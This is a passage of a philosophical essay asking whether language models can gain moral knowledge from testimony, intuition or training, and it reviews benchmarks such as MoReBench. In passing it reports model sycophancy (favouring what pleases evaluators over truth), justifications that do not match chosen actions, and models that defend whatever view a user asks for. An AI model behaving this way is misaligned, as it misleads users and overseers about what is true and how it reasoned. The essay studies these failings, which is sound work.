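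On Bealer's account, testimony counts as evidence only through a theory built from one's own experience and intuitions. A system with neither would therefore get no evidence from testimony that cruelty is wrong, or even that Paris is in France. This seems too strict, and Bealer says his argument doesn't commit him to it. Someone who thinks a machine can learn geography from books will need a different account, which might also allow it to learn morality.

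People have both defended and condemned slavery in writing. A machine that believed whatever most authors said would have accepted slavery if its texts came from certain times and places. To do better, it would have to tell which authors were good judges of moral questions, which already takes some moral judgement.

Adjusting the model with human feedback doesn't remove the problem. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how rewarding answers that match users' beliefs has led models to favour what appeals to human evaluators over what is true, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This may do little harm if the evaluators are good moral judges, but otherwise the model will learn their mistakes.

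Testimony also can pass on only knowledge that someone acquired in another way. If people know that the amusement principle is true, a machine could perhaps learn it from them. But Field's question about why human moral beliefs match the moral facts would then apply to the machine's beliefs too.

### Bealer's telepathic guesser

A language model seems a lot like a creature Bealer imagines, whose correct guesses about hard theorems come by telepathy from cleverer beings on a distant planet. Those beings worked the theorems out by ordinary reasoning. The creature does not know they exist, and it is not intelligent enough to prove the theorems or even to tell whether they are consistent with one another. Bealer thinks that its guess that Fermat's Last Theorem is true plainly gives it no evidence for the theorem.

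In a note, he replaces the telepathy with a built-in disposition to guess. He adds that it wouldn't matter if such guesses had, unnoticed, helped the creature's ancestors survive, because "guessing is still guessing". These versions are closer to a language model, which doesn't receive its answers from anyone at the moment it gives them. Training has left it with dispositions to answer in certain ways because they produced text that matched human writing or pleased human evaluators. If it is right about cruelty, that is because of people's moral thinking.

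Unlike the creature, which knows nothing about the beings who cause its guesses, a language model has plenty of information about people and how developers train models. It could work out that its moral verdicts tend to match ours. Its verdicts would then be more like a calculator's readings, which Bealer counts as evidence about arithmetic for someone in the right epistemic situation. But people can check a calculator by counting. The model's verdicts are good evidence of what people *think* is wrong, and they are evidence of what *is* wrong only if people are good judges of it.

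Another difference counts against the model. Bealer's superior beings worked out their theorems from intuitions and proofs, so they have excellent evidence for them. Nobody has a proof of the amusement principle. If human moral intuitions don't track the moral facts either, then humans lack the kind of evidence the superior beings have, and the model learned its verdicts from people who were also guessing.

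### Whether giving reasons makes a difference

A language model can also explain its verdicts and revise them, which Bealer's creature cannot do with its theorems. When asked why the guard is acting wrongly, the model can mention the prisoner's pain and the lack of any good purpose. If it is then told that the "guard" is a medic using the shocks to restart the prisoner's heart, it can withdraw the verdict.

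Suppose the superior beings sent the creature proofs as well as guesses, and made it intelligent enough to follow them. It would stop guessing, because it could see that each step was correct. A model that can follow the reasons for a verdict might be in a similar position. But its reasons for condemning the guard lead back to the amusement principle or some wider principle about suffering. If we ask the model to justify that principle, it will eventually run out of reasons, as we do. People can then say that the principle simply strikes them as true. The ability to give reasons therefore distinguishes the model from the guesser when the model derives a verdict from a principle, but not when it accepts a basic principle.

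The reasons a model gives may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports a study of 13 language models using a scale of moral development. Reasoning at the scale's two highest stages, 5 and 6, appeals to things like social contracts and universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of these stages, regardless of their size or the prompt. This roughly reverses the usual human pattern. In some of the models, the stated justification also did not match the chosen action. The study proposes testing models on dilemmas where the most impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct action, to see which they follow.

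This means we can't infer from a model's good explanation that it reached its verdict by reasoning. It doesn't show that models never act on their reasons, since people make up justifications after the fact too.

Some philosophers would allow that the model could have moral knowledge even if it were a guesser. Bealer's example is about evidence, and he leaves room for the reliabilist view that a person can have knowledge without evidence. On that view, the creature in his example may know its theorems, and a model whose moral verdicts were reliable enough might know that cruelty is wrong. We would then want to measure how reliable its verdicts are.

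### What agreement with human judgement can show

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 for *Beyond Verdicts* and found that researchers mostly test whether language models match human judgements about carefully prepared cases.

MoReBench, a test that Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, assesses a language model's reasoning as well as its verdict. For each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, professional philosophers listed what a good analysis should include, and another language model checks the answers against that list. Leading models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent.

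*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) argues that this result is too pessimistic. An open-ended answer can leave out a point that the model would recognise as relevant, so Zhu and Lazar gave the models the philosophers' task of writing the list. On 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from three frontier models covered 83.6–89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' lists, while the same models' open-ended answers had scored about 70 per cent. Four much smaller models improved even more, from 53.5–58.4 per cent to 81.2–86.2 per cent.

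They also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than MoReBench's instructions allowed. After they had language models rewrite 44 per cent of the criteria to be more general, the average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

These results are good evidence that language models can identify the considerations philosophers regard as relevant, but I would not treat the exact percentages as a measure of moral judgement.

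The small models did nearly as well as the large ones, which suggests that writing a list mostly tests familiarity with common moral considerations. Language models also did the rewriting and the scoring, and they may favour one another's phrasing. As Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody has given people the open-ended task, so we can't tell whether 60 per cent is better or worse than a human score.

If human moral judgement is reliable, a model's high score on a human test is evidence that the model is reliable too. But even a perfect score would not show that human moral judgement is reliable. Uggle engineers could train a model on Uggle literature, test it against lists written by Uggle philosophers, and find that it covers 89 per cent of their points, including how inventive the torture was and how long the pain lasted.

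Agreement is also a poor standard for judging a model that might know better than we do. Zhu and Lazar compared lists from 11 models with the philosophers' lists for 100 dilemmas, choosing dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have made the most points that the models had missed. Even so, they counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only a philosopher had made. Many of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. We can't tell whether these are insights or padding without judging whether they matter morally.

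In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which models may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They want tests of moral competence, meaning the capacity to give acceptable answers for the right reasons. According to an account of their work from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they expect proof of competence to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Like the philosophers' guarantee, this infers reliability from competence. Such tests could show that a model responds to the prisoner's pain rather than to incidental wording, but testers have to assume that pain counts against an act, because the tests could not show it.

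Other researchers avoid using human judgement as the standard. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring a model's competence by structural conditions before deciding which values it should have. It also mentions work that tests whether a model's justification survives critical scrutiny. Both approaches could detect a model that contradicts itself or gives bad arguments, but Uggles might also pass because they reason well.

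### Intuitions of the machine's own

A machine might not need testimony if the amusement principle seemed true to it. On Boghossian's view, the fact that the principle seemed true would give the machine some justification for believing it, as it does for us.

We couldn't easily find out whether a machine had seemings. A model trained on human writing has learned how people describe their intuitions, so it could write "it just seems wrong" even if it had no seemings. Williamson looks for intellectual seemings in himself and finds none, so even a sincere and conscious machine might not be able to tell us whether it had them.

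Behaviour might be a better guide. According to Bealer, a false appeal to authority can briefly make a person believe almost anything, but intuitions are collectively much harder to shift. Language models' verdicts often look more like such beliefs than like intuitions. Zhu and Lazar cite experiments in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. A system that defends whichever view the user asks for may be more like an actor than a person whose intuitions change.

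Realistic cases may be harder for models than the usual tests suggest. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and colleagues found that models generally did better than non-expert people on standard moral vignettes. But the researchers think such tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning, because the vignettes point out the morally relevant facts instead of leaving models to pick them out from everything else.

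None of this shows that models waver about whether torture for amusement is wrong, and people's verdicts also change with irrelevant details. A firm verdict wouldn't prove much either, since developers can train a model to stick to its answers.

If the principle does seem true to a machine, though, its training could have worked like Stratton-Lake's brain implant, which produces seemings that give no support to belief, or like a good education, which helps a student see what is wrong with cruelty. The same doubt arises about our own seemings, so it gives us no reason to trust ours and dismiss the machine's.

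A machine that learned its morality from us can't give our intuitions much independent support, because it may just be repeating them. Its agreement would be much stronger evidence if it had never encountered human moral writing or feedback and still came to find the amusement principle obvious, since neither a shared culture nor a shared evolutionary history could explain the agreement. Even then, the machine might have come to condemn cruelty because it had to cooperate with others, which could explain its belief whether or not the belief was true.

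### Choosing concepts for machines

Shamik Dasgupta claims that the ethics of AI involves choosing concepts, not discovering facts. Werner's example of Lucy and Carol, whose equally clear concepts of badness differ over lying, can illustrate the idea. Developers could train one machine to use Lucy's concept and another to use Carol's, and each machine might apply its concept without error. If Dasgupta is right, the developers still have to decide which concept to give their machines, but there is no further fact about lying for them to discover.

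*Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori* discusses alternative normative concepts, and Boghossian's reply to talk of such concepts also applies to artificial systems. Developers who ask which concept a machine *ought* to use already treat that "ought" as privileged. They can choose the concept well or badly, so choosing one doesn't free them from moral questions.

A robust non-naturalist will agree, and will add that whether the choice is good or bad doesn't depend on the developers' attitudes. But this doesn't tell the developers how to find out which choice is good. They could ask the machine, but if they have already trained it on Lucy's verdicts, it will probably recommend Lucy's concept.
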